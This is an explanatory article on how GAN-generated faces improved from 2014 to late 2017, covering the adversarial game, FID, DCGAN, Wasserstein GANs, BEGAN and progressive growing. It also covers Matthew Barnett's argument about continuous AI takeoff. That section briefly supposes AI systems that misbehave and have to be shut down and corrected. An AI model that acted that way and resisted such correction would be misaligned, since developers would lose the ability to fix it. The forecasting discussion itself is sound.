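# How GAN-generated faces became photorealistic, 2014–2020, and what that says about the 2022 leap in image generation

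## What were the face generators of 2014–2020, and why are they cited in the debate on sudden AI progress?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or the generator's work. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal published the method in June 2014, and most work on realistic image generation used some version of it for the rest of the decade. GANs became best known for generating human faces. The first models made small grey faces that nobody would take for photographs. StyleGAN2, which Nvidia researchers published in December 2019, made portraits of nonexistent people that many viewers could not tell from photographs.

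In January 2019 Goodfellow posted a row of five generated faces on Twitter with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to the five papers behind them. An online introduction to the subject, *Generative Adversarial Networks*, reproduces the post, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis*, name the models from left to right:

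- June 2014: the original GAN, from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues' *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).
- November 2015: DCGAN, from Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala, who built both networks out of convolutional layers, the standard kind for images.
- June 2016: CoGAN, from Ming-Yu Liu and Oncel Tuzel, who coupled two GANs so that they learned two related kinds of image together.
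- October 2017: progressive growing, from Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia, who began training on tiny images and raised the resolution in stages.
- December 2018: StyleGAN, from Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, who redesigned the generator so that its random input acts on the image at every scale.

The gaps between the papers are 17, 7, 16 and 14 months, which add up to the four and a half years in the caption. An earlier version of the row had been published before Goodfellow posted his. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, printed the row with the first four models as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The row is a vivid illustration of progress but a poor measure of it, because it shows one hand-picked face per model and the papers did not all train on the same photographs.

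### The adversarial game

The generator's layers turn a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image, $G(z)$. Each new code gives a different image, so anyone with a trained generator can make as many faces as they like. The discriminator takes an image $x$ and estimates the probability, $D(x)$, that it came from the training photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

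Both networks play for the same quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real photographs and is highest when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 1. The second is an average over generated images and is highest when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 0. If the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated face 0.2, the sum is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8$, about −0.33 (a perfect discriminator would reach 0). If the generator improves until its face gets 0.6, the second term becomes $\log 0.4$ and the sum falls to about −1.02. The generator can't affect the first term, so it can lower the total only by making images that the discriminator rates as more likely to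 be real.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes, turn them into images, and draw a batch of real photographs of the same size.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights a little in the direction that raises $V$.
3. Draw fresh codes, hold the discriminator fixed, and work backwards through both networks to find how each weight of the generator would have to change to lower $V$. Make that change.
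4. Repeat.

Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator updates per generator update but used one, which required the least computation. They also changed the generator's goal in practice. Early in training, generated images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes flat, which leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from. So they trained it to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the discriminator computes its probabilities from a raw score with the usual logistic function and gives a fake a 0.001 probability of being real, the gradient with respect to that score has size 0.001 under the original goal and 0.999 under the replacement.

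No one defines a face in this procedure. Liu and colleagues point out that a programmer could not write down a formula for "felineness", and that a GAN does not require one, because the discriminator learns from the training images whatever separates them from the generator's output. If every training image contains a cat, the generator can only succeed by producing cats. The same code trained on photographs of dogs yields a dog generator. Because the training set determines what a GAN depicts, the period produced separate models for portraits, bedrooms and cars.

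Adversarial training also explains why GAN images were sharp when those of rival methods were often blurry. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, illustrates this with a model that had to predict the next frame in a video of a turning head. Because the head could move in several slightly different ways, a model that minimises the average squared error outputs the mean of the possible frames, in which the ears nearly vanish and the eyes blur. A discriminator can easily reject a blurred face, so adding a GAN objective pushed the model to produce one plausible frame.

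What would a finished GAN look like? For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated images. If an image is three times as likely to turn up among the photographs as among the generator's output, the best answer is 0.75. When the two distributions coincide the answer is one half everywhere, and $V$ equals $\log\frac12 + \log\frac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against an optimal discriminator, and that it reaches it only by matching the training data exactly.

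The proof assumes that both players can take any form and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks have a fixed number of weights and take small, noisy steps, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee does not hold for such networks. GANs were hard to train because each improvement in one network changes the problem that the other has to solve. If the generator improves faster than the discriminator, it can collapse, turning many different latent codes into the same few images. The five faces in Goodfellow's row all come from the same game, and much of the difference between them comes from work on training it stably and at larger sizes.

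### Putting a number on realism

$V$ cannot serve as a quality score because it depends on how good the current discriminator is. Most of the field instead settled on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). That paper was mainly about stabilising training by giving the two networks separate learning rates.

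To compute it, one feeds the training photographs to Inception-v3, an image classifier that researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's final label does not matter here. What counts is the list of numbers in its last pooling layer, just before the label, which works as a summary of what the image contains. Over all the photographs one takes the mean $m_w$ of these lists and their covariance matrix $C_w$, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. Then one does the same for generated images (Heusel and colleagues used 50,000) and obtains $m$ and $C$. The distance between the two sets is

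$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Suppose the FID used a single feature instead of a long list. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the variances are 1 and 4. The first part of the FID is $(1-0)^2 = 1$ and the second is $1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1$, so the FID is 2. Half of it comes from the difference in means and half from the generated images being too spread out. A generator whose images all looked alike would also have a higher second part, because its images would be too little spread out.

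Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles, swirling and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage each time. The older Inception Score, which doesn't use the real images, fluctuated or stayed flat. In the worst case it moved the wrong way. FID still has known limitations. It compares only means and covariances, relies on the features of one classifier, and combines the quality of single images and the variety of the whole set into one number. As a one-dimensional example of the first limitation, a set in which half the values are −1 and half are +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard bell curve, so the formula gives a distance of zero between them.

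FID scores also depend on the dataset. Heusel and colleagues trained the same DCGAN design with the same update rule on celebrity portraits and on photographs of bedrooms, and got an FID of 12.5 for the portraits and 57.5 for the bedrooms. A fall in FID over several years is therefore meaningful only if the dataset stays the same.

### Fast and still continuous

The faces came into the debate over AI "takeoff", the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. One side expects a discontinuity, a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, while the other expects continuous progress. In 2019 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, described the continuous view as he understood it, because he thought much of the disagreement came from people misreading it.

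Barnett defined progress as continuous when AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating from the past, so that no single project ever pulls far ahead of everything before it. Other writers had called this view "slow" or "soft" takeoff. Barnett disliked both words because they describe how quickly progress happens in calendar time. He thought the important question was whether one project could break the trend and gain abilities far greater than its predecessors'.

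Barnett used GANs to illustrate the difference. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Four years is quick by human standards, but in his account no project leapt ahead by a huge margin, and each paper made minor improvements to the previous one and used more computing power. He expected GAN video to improve gradually too, from short low-resolution clips to high definition, and said it would be a surprise if somebody produced high-definition GAN video in late 2019.

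If the best FID on some dataset halves every year, a paper that halves it a year after the last record is on trend, however striking its pictures look beside the old ones. A paper that suddenly cuts it by a factor of 32 would make five years of progress at once. That would be a discontinuity, which Barnett's claim rules out. Five pictures spread over four and a half years could look much the same in either case. Barnett gave no scores. His claim that the steps were small rests on his reading of the papers and needs to be checked against measurements.

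His definition also treats a break from the trend and one project's large lead as a single condition, though they don't always occur together. A new technique that anyone may copy could lift every laboratory off the old trend within months. Extrapolation would then have failed, but no single project would have the lead that worries people in the takeoff debate. This distinction matters little for the GAN years, when Nvidia's group was behind both of the last two models in Goodfellow's row. It matters more for 2022, when several laboratories moved to a different kind of generator at about the same time.

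Barnett cared about the question because it affects whether developers can learn from their mistakes. If each system is only slightly more capable than the ones before it, they can notice a system that misbehaves, shut it down and correct the next one. If one system jumps far ahead, they have to get its goals right the first time. A reader objected that face generation had only become a research target in 2014, so easy gains were still available. Barnett answered that he had offered GANs as an example of progress that was both continuous and quick, not as evidence that general AI would follow the same course. His use of the example requires only that the improvement really was continuous.

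### Fidelity, range and control

In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen produced convincing pictures from written descriptions of almost anything. Both were diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, and to much of the public their arrival seemed sudden. The GAN portraits are also cited as evidence that this leap was mainly in subject range and control by text. On this view, the portraits had already achieved convincing image quality, but few people had noticed.

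Max Roser comes close to this in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), which extends Goodfellow's row of faces to nine pictures, from the 2014 GAN to Imagen. He writes that generated images became hard to tell from photographs in 2017, and that the systems later broadened from faces to "almost any prompt". But his captions follow the most advanced systems of the time, and the subject changes partway through the series. A face from 2019 and a Pomeranian on a throne from 2022 cannot show by themselves whether quality rose, fell or stayed the same in between.

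Testing the claim requires distinguishing fidelity, range and control. Fidelity, or photorealism, is how easily the images pass for photographs, whatever they show. Range is how many subjects one model covers, from a narrow domain such as aligned portraits to the open domain of any subject and scene. Control is how precisely a user can specify what the image should contain.

An image generator can be strong in fidelity, range or control through text and weak in the other two. StyleGAN made high-fidelity portraits, but each trained model covered only one subject, and users couldn't describe the person they wanted in words. Other GANs aimed for range. A commentary on one of them, *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), contrasts a GAN that makes only faces with a single network that makes many classes of object on request, and calls the second problem much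 harder. The network's dogs looked very good, but a butterfly was not quite right, and the lettuce in a burger turned into melted cheese.

Control over what GANs generate is nearly as old as GANs themselves. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) appeared five months after the original GAN paper and gave both networks an extra input, so that the user could ask for a given kind of image. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) used a written description as that input, a method called text conditioning, six years before Imagen. Text control itself was therefore not new in 2022. If something jumped, it was how well text control worked and how wide a range of subjects it covered.

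FID combines fidelity and variety into one score, measured against a single reference set. It doesn't measure control, so a system whose images didn't match their prompts could still score well if its images as a whole resembled the real images in that set.

The claim about 2022 can be tested. If it is right, then on a single subject, such as portraits or bedrooms, the diffusion models of 2021 and 2022 should be little better than the best GANs of 2020, or at most ahead by as much as the earlier trend would predict. A sharp drop in FID on the same photographs would count against the claim.

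Early reactions to DALL-E 2 seem to favour the claim, since they describe a system with enormous range that was weak at faces, which GANs had mastered. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, one user reported that faces in crowd scenes soon lost coherence and that the system struggled to keep track of which traits belonged to which of two characters. *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* also lists realistic faces as a weakness, but it relies on the same user's test and adds that many of the results were good by the standards of a few months earlier.

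But OpenAI had deliberately interfered with DALL-E 2's faces. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted the company as saying it had used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces, and took this to mean that OpenAI had disrupted realistic faces in general. The quote covers only real individuals, so the commenter may have read too much into it. Either way, DALL-E 2's bad faces are weak evidence about what its method could do.

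## How did generated faces improve between 2014 and mid-2017?

### The first faces

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their 2014 networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of objects and animals, and the Toronto Face Database. Its face images are greyscale and measure 48 by 48 pixels, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. This design has no built-in link between neighbouring pixels, so the generator had to learn from the data that they are related.

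*Generative Adversarial Nets* shows random samples rather than the best ones, and places the nearest training photograph beside them to show that the generator had not simply memorised faces. To score the model, Goodfellow and colleagues put a small bell curve around each generated face and calculated how probable the resulting distribution made photographs that the model had not seen. On faces the GAN scored 2,057, where higher is better. Two of the three rival models scored 1,909 and 1,890, and the third, a stack of autoencoders, scored 2,110. By this measure the first GAN was roughly level with other methods, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the measure is noisy and works badly on high-dimensional data such as images.

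Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, called the natural images from the 2014 method "noisy and incomprehensible". Making the images bigger and cleaner meant dealing with two problems in training.

### Why training broke down

One problem was that the generator often got no useful signal. Against an optimal discriminator, the value of the game is

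$$-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are. It is zero when they coincide and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they have no images in common. At that maximum the whole expression is zero, and it stays at zero however near or far the two distributions are.

Suppose an image is just a position on a line, with all real images at 0 and all generated images at 10. The divergence is $\log 2$. If the generator moves its images to 0.1, they are much closer to the real ones, but the divergence is still $\log 2$, so its gradient can't show the generator which way to move them.

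Something close to this happens in real training. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and faces occupy a very thin slice of all possible images. A generator's output occupies another thin slice, which may barely touch the first. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, gives this as one reason that a nearly perfect discriminator can exist and that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. To measure the effect, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze a generator, trained a discriminator against it from scratch, and tracked the size of the gradient the generator would have received under the original goal. In what they called the best case, the gradient fell by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

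Goodfellow's replacement goal, in which the generator raises $\log D(G(z))$, restores the gradient but does not make it reliable. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that as the discriminator approaches its optimum, the generator gets either vanishing or very unstable gradients, depending on which goal it uses. Higher resolution makes this problem worse. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) points out that fakes are easier to spot in larger images, and that memory limits force researchers to train on larger images in smaller batches.

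The other problem was mode collapse, in which the generator maps many latent codes to a few images. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario". An ordinary discriminator looks at one image at a time, so a generator that has found one convincing face can keep producing it until the discriminator learns to reject it. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from mode dropping, in which the generator covers most of the training data but leaves out some kinds of image. Collapse is easy to see in a grid of samples, but dropping is much harder to spot because a handful of good portraits doesn't show which types of face are missing.

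Karras and colleagues observed that mode collapse tended to happen within a dozen batches. It commonly began when the discriminator overshot and produced exaggerated gradients for the generator, after which the signals in both networks kept growing.

Keeping the discriminator ahead of the generator guards against mode collapse, but training it too well leaves the generator with too little gradient to learn from. Researchers had to balance the two networks by hand, and much of the work of the next three years went into making training less sensitive to that balance.

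### LAPGAN: one generator per scale

*Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, June 2015) introduced LAPGAN, which avoids the difficulty of large images because no single network has to generate a whole one. It uses a Laplacian pyramid, an old image-processing technique that stores a picture as a tiny version of itself plus the detail lost at each halving in size.

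A row of four brightness values shows the idea. Take 10, 14, 20, 20. Averaging in pairs gives 12, 20. Stretching that back to four values gives 12, 12, 20, 20, and the detail lost is the difference, −2, 2, 0, 0. Anyone who has the small row and the differences can rebuild the original exactly. (The real pyramid also blurs and smooths.)

LAPGAN generates the differences. To make a 64×64 image with four generators:

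1. The first generator turns random numbers into an 8×8 image.
2. The program enlarges it to 16×16, which leaves it blurry.
3. The second generator takes the blurry image and fresh random numbers, and produces a 16×16 difference image. Adding the two gives a sharper picture.
4. The third and fourth generators repeat this at 32×32 and 64×64.

Each generator has its own discriminator, which also receives the blurry image and predicts whether the detail came from the same real picture. Denton and colleagues trained each level separately, so each network had a small, well-defined task.

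Denton and colleagues trained on photographs of objects and animals, at 32×32 and 96×96 pixels, rather than on faces. They also used scenes such as bedrooms, towers and churches from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by category, which they shrank to 64×64. The samples scored higher than a standard GAN's on likelihood, and volunteers mistook the 32×32 samples for photographs more often than they did the standard GAN's. The scene samples looked best, but each one started from a real photograph shrunk to 4×4 pixels, which supplied the rough layout of light and dark.

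The LAPGAN paper acknowledges that no discriminator compares a finished image with a photograph, so each step can be plausible even when the whole image is not. On the 96×96 photographs, the samples stayed sharp but lost clear object shapes. Radford and colleagues found that LAPGAN's objects looked "wobbly" and blamed the noise that comes from chaining several models.

### DCGAN: rules for a network that trains

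Convolutional layers slide small filters across an image, so they build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. They had already transformed image recognition, but earlier attempts to scale up GANs with them had failed, and that failure is what had led Denton's group to the pyramid. Radford and colleagues ran into the same trouble. In November 2015, after what they called extensive exploration, they published a family of designs that trained stably on several datasets. They called it DCGAN, for deep convolutional GAN, and reduced it to five rules:

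- Let the network learn how to shrink and enlarge images, using convolutions that move in steps, in place of fixed operations such as taking the maximum of each small patch.
- Use batch normalisation in both networks. This rescales the inputs to each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch.
- Remove the fully connected hidden layers.
- In the generator, use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, except at the output, which uses a function that keeps pixel values within bounds.
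- In the discriminator, use a "leaky" ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through.

Batch normalisation was critical. Without it, deep generators failed to start learning and tended to collapse every sample to a single point. But applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. They found these rules by trial and error, not from the theory of the adversarial game. For example, they lowered the learning rate to 0.0002 because the suggested 0.001 was too high.

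The generator illustrated in the DCGAN paper starts from 100 random numbers, reshapes them into a small stack of feature maps, and doubles their size four times to produce a 64×64 colour image. For faces, the researchers searched the web for the names of 10,000 people, collected 3 million images, and used a face detector to extract about 350,000 usable faces, a far messier set than the Toronto Face Database.

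They also found that arithmetic on the latent codes changed the generated faces in predictable ways. They averaged the codes of three faces that shared a visible trait, because single codes gave unstable results. When they added and subtracted these averages, the generator produced faces with the matching combination of traits. They also made a "turn" direction from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and adding it to a random code reliably rotated the face. Moving gradually from one code to another changed the image smoothly, which suggests that the network had learned something general about its subject rather than memorizing training images.

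Many problems remained. The generated bedrooms, which Radford and colleagues examined most closely, had patches of noise that repeated across different samples, for instance on the baseboards of beds. If training went on too long, some of the filters collapsed into a single oscillating pattern. Even a perfect model could not have produced a convincing portrait at 64×64 pixels, which is too small to show pores, strands of hair and reflections.

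### CoGAN, briefly

The third picture in Goodfellow's row came from *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, June 2016). The paper aimed to train pairs of GANs to make matching images, such as the same person with and without glasses, from photographs that did not come in matched pairs. The two generators share their first layers, which determine the broad content, and have separate last layers for the details. Because both images start from the same broad content, the easiest way for the generators to produce convincing images is to draw the same face.

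CoGAN was trained at 128×128 pixels on CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA), a set of celebrity photographs labeled for traits. It generated pairs of faces with and without blond hair, a smile or eyeglasses. Its images had twice the side length of DCGAN's, which came from a different group. But the paper's measurements covered only how well paired images of handwritten digits matched, not how real the faces looked, so it is weak evidence about photorealism at that date.

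### The Wasserstein loss and its gradient penalty

In January 2017 Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou proposed the Wasserstein GAN, which changes the quantity that training minimises to the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. In the example of images on a line, the distance is 10 when the generated images are at 10, and 0.1 when they are at 0.1. The score therefore falls as the generator improves, even when the real and generated images don't overlap.

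The discriminator changes with it. It no longer gives a probability but an unrestricted score, and researchers call it a critic for that reason. The game becomes

$$\min_G \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of functions whose output changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the image. Without this limit a critic could make the gap as large as it liked by multiplying all its scores. With it, the best critic for the line example is one that loses a point for each unit of distance from 0. The gap is then 10 when the generated images are at 10, and the slope is the same everywhere, so the generator always gets a direction to move in.

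The limit is hard to enforce. The Wasserstein GAN enforced it by clipping, which forces every weight of the critic into a small range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, April 2017) showed that clipping often caused the failures that remained. It pushed most weights to the two ends of the range and limited the critic to learning very simple functions. In a 12-layer network on toy data, the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges tested.

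They replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope. The critic minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a generated image, $x$ is a real one, and $\hat{x}$ is a blend of the two in random proportions. The term $\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2$ measures how steeply the critic's score changes at $\hat{x}$. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 throughout, so a slope of 1.3 or 0.7 adds $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$ to the loss, while a slope of exactly 1 adds nothing. They check the slope only at blends because checking every possible image is infeasible, and because in theory the best critic has slope 1 along straight lines joining matched real and generated images. The critic gets five updates for each generator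 update, which is safe because a well-trained critic's slope no longer falls to nearly zero.

To test whether this made training easier, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random, varying depth, width, normalisation and type of unit, and trained each on 32×32 photographs with both the standard loss and the new one. They counted a run as a success if its Inception Score, where higher is better, passed a given threshold. A standard DCGAN scored 7.24. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the new loss, 42 with both, none only with the old loss, and 11 with neither. At a threshold of 7, 104 succeeded only with the new loss, 5 with both, 1 only with the old loss, and 90 with neither. The difference is very large, but they said they had chosen the range of designs to show their method working, so the ratio would not hold for every network.

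"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" (2017) introduced a method by which previously untrainable networks could be trained, including one with 101 layers. The method did not improve the images from any given design, and training took longer than with DCGAN. Unlike the original GAN's loss, its loss tracked image quality, so researchers could tell from the loss curve whether training was progressing. The paper shows no faces. Its largest images were 128×128 bedrooms, generated by a network trained on LSUN, which Gulrajani and colleagues thought at least comparable to the best published.

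### BEGAN's portraits

The best faces of early 2017 came from Google. In March, *BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017) used an autoencoder as the discriminator, an idea from an earlier model called EBGAN. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, usually 64 in BEGAN, and rebuilds the image from that list. The discriminator learns to rebuild real photographs accurately and generated images badly, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator rebuilds well.

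BEGAN's main addition is an automatic way of keeping the two networks in balance. If $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the rebuilding error on real photographs and $\mathcal{L}(G(z))$ the error on generated ones, training tries to hold the second at a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the first. A weight $k_t$ sets how much effort the discriminator puts into rejecting generated images, and it changes at every step:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \lambda_k\left(\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(G(z))\right)$$

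Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the error on photographs is 0.10, so the target for generated images is 0.05. If their error is only 0.03, the generator is ahead, the bracket is positive, and $k_t$ rises a little, which makes the discriminator stricter. If the error is 0.08, $k_t$ falls. This automatically adjusts the balance between the two networks, which researchers had been doing by trial and error.

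The fraction $\gamma$ also controls the tradeoff between variety and quality. At 0.3 the faces looked too much alike, and raising it to 0.7 made them more varied but added visible faults.

Berthelot and colleagues trained a GAN on 360,000 celebrity faces with more varied poses than those in CelebA. They chose faces because people are good at noticing flaws in them. The 128×128 model took about two and a half days to train on four GPUs. The researchers believed its samples were the first anatomically coherent results at high resolution, apart from those of a stacked GAN that had shown promise on birds and flowers. Models at resolutions up to 256×256 kept the faces coherent but lost sharpness.

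*BEGAN* also reports that its samples included no glasses, few older people, and more women than men. Profiles came out worse than frontal views, which the paper attributes to a shortage of profiles in the data. The latent code that best reproduced a photograph of someone smoking gave a face without the cigarette. These are symptoms of mode dropping, which controlling the average reconstruction error can't fix. *Unbalanced GANs* (2020) argues that BEGAN cannot solve mode collapse because it matches the distribution of reconstruction errors, not of images.

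BEGAN's success with faces also did not carry over to other subjects. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it had an Inception Score of 5.62, below the 6.16 that Gulrajani and colleagues list for a DCGAN and the 7.86 they list for their own best network trained without labels. This gap is a reason to be careful about inferring general progress from faces.

### The state of the art in mid-2017

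By mid-2017, a GAN could make a plausible portrait at 128×128 pixels if its training remained stable. That October, Karras and colleagues wrote that GANs produced sharp images, but only at fairly small resolutions and with somewhat limited variation, and that training was still unstable. No group had a large lead. The advances came from different groups, which often shared people as well as ideas. Chintala helped write the LAPGAN, DCGAN and Wasserstein GAN papers, and Metz went from DCGAN to BEGAN. This fits Barnett's description of papers that each improve a little on the last, at least for these three years.

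One exception to the small images of this period came at the start of June 2017, when Marchesi (2017), in *Megapixel Size Image Creation using Generative Adversarial Networks*, presented faces at 1024×1024 pixels. They had four times as many pixels as the 512×512 images he believed were the previous largest. Marchesi worked for a company called Happy Finish and needed a picture for a campaign about how British media misrepresent new mothers. He trained an enlarged DCGAN on fewer than 2,000 photographs of women's faces from magazines and social media.

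Two adjustments made this possible. He gave the networks an extra update every 50 steps, which kept their losses fluctuating within a limited range. When generating images, he drew the numbers in each latent code from between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of the usual −1 to 1. This removed many of the visible faults but probably reduced variety, because codes near the middle of the range differ less from one another. His graphics card's memory limited him to six images per batch at full size, compared with 128 at 192×192.

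The faces had less detail than their pixel count suggests. About 70% of the training photographs were smaller than 512×512, so Marchesi had to enlarge them, and the network could learn fine detail only from the rest. Karras and colleagues acknowledged that he had reached a megapixel first but judged their own faces far more varied and better looking. They were comparing a rival's work with their own, and the two models had trained on different photographs. But Marchesi's network had seen fewer than 2,000 faces, which limited the variety it could produce.

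## How did progressive growing reach megapixel faces in late 2017?

In October 2017, Karras and colleagues used progressive growing, the method behind the fourth face in Goodfellow's row, to generate 1024×1024 portraits. These had 64 times as many pixels as the 128×128 faces of a few months earlier.

### Why large images were hard

A 64×64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a 1024×1024 one of about 3.1 million. Every extra number is another place where generated faces can differ consistently from photographs, so the discriminator can tell them apart more easily as images get larger. This was already easy at small sizes. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators against a DCGAN whose samples they considered remarkably good, and some reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. *StackGAN++* (2017),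 a paper on generating images in stages, explains the problem geometrically. In a space with so many dimensions, the real and generated distributions are very unlikely to overlap, and the generator needs that overlap for a useful gradient.

Karras and colleagues cited *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016), by Augustus Odena and colleagues, to support the claim that fakes are easier to spot at higher resolution. Odena's group gave generated images to an image classifier and counted how often it recognised the intended subject. The classifier did better at 128×128 than at 32×32 for 84.4% of the ImageNet classes. This shows that larger images carry more usable information, which a discriminator could also exploit, but it doesn't directly test how easily a network spots fakes.

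Memory was the other constraint. During training, a GPU has to store the output of every layer for every image in the batch. Karras and colleagues could fit only three images at full size, compared with the 64 that Gulrajani and colleagues had used at 128×128. Gradients from three images are noisy, and batch normalisation, which Radford and colleagues had found critical, has to estimate an average and a spread from just those three.

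LAPGAN and StackGAN++ both divided the work among several generators. Karras and colleagues used one generator and one discriminator, and added layers to both during training.

### Growing the networks

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Build a small generator that turns a latent code of 512 numbers into a 4×4 image, and a discriminator that mirrors it. Shrink the training photographs to 4×4 and train until the discriminator has seen 800,000 real images, counting repeats.
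2. Add a block of layers to the end of the generator and a matching block to the start of the discriminator, so that both now handle 8×8 images. Phase the new layers in gradually over the next 800,000 images.
3. Train at the new size for another 800,000 images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images measure 1024×1024, which takes eight doublings.

A 4×4 face is little more than a patch of skin colour against a background, so the first layers have a simple task. Each new block then only has to add the detail that appears when the image doubles in width and height. *Progressive Growing of GANs* describes each stage as a much simpler task than turning a code directly into a megapixel image.

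Step 2 is gradual because a new block starts with random weights and would otherwise wreck the output of a generator that already works. During the transition, the generator produces two versions of the image. One is the old, smaller output with each pixel copied into a 2×2 square, and the other comes from the new layers. The final image is

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{new}}$$

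where $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the old version gives a pixel a brightness of 100 and the new layers give it 140, the result is 110 when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and 130 when it is 0.75. The discriminator blends its old and new input layers in the same way, and the training photographs are themselves a mixture of the two resolutions during the transition. Otherwise the discriminator could reject generated images just for being blurrier.

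All the earlier layers keep training after new ones are added. The discriminator always evaluates the whole picture, which no discriminator in LAPGAN did. The generator's early layers, which work at 32×32 or below, hold about 21 million of its 23.1 million weights, while the last block holds about 7,000.

Karras and colleagues mainly used the Wasserstein loss with its gradient penalty, but progressive growing did not depend on it. They also reached 1024×1024 with a least-squares loss, although this was less stable and they had to add noise inside the discriminator to stop training from spiralling out of control.

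### Keeping small batches stable

Growing the networks did not solve the problem of tiny batches. For that, Karras and colleagues changed three details of the networks.

**Minibatch standard deviation** works against mode collapse by adding a layer that calculates each feature's standard deviation across the batch, averages the results into a single number, and gives that number to the discriminator as an extra input. Suppose one feature has the values 0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 2.0 on four photographs and 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 on four generated faces. The standard deviations are about 0.70 and 0.07, so the discriminator can reject the second batch for its lack of variety, which pushes the generator to produce more varied faces.

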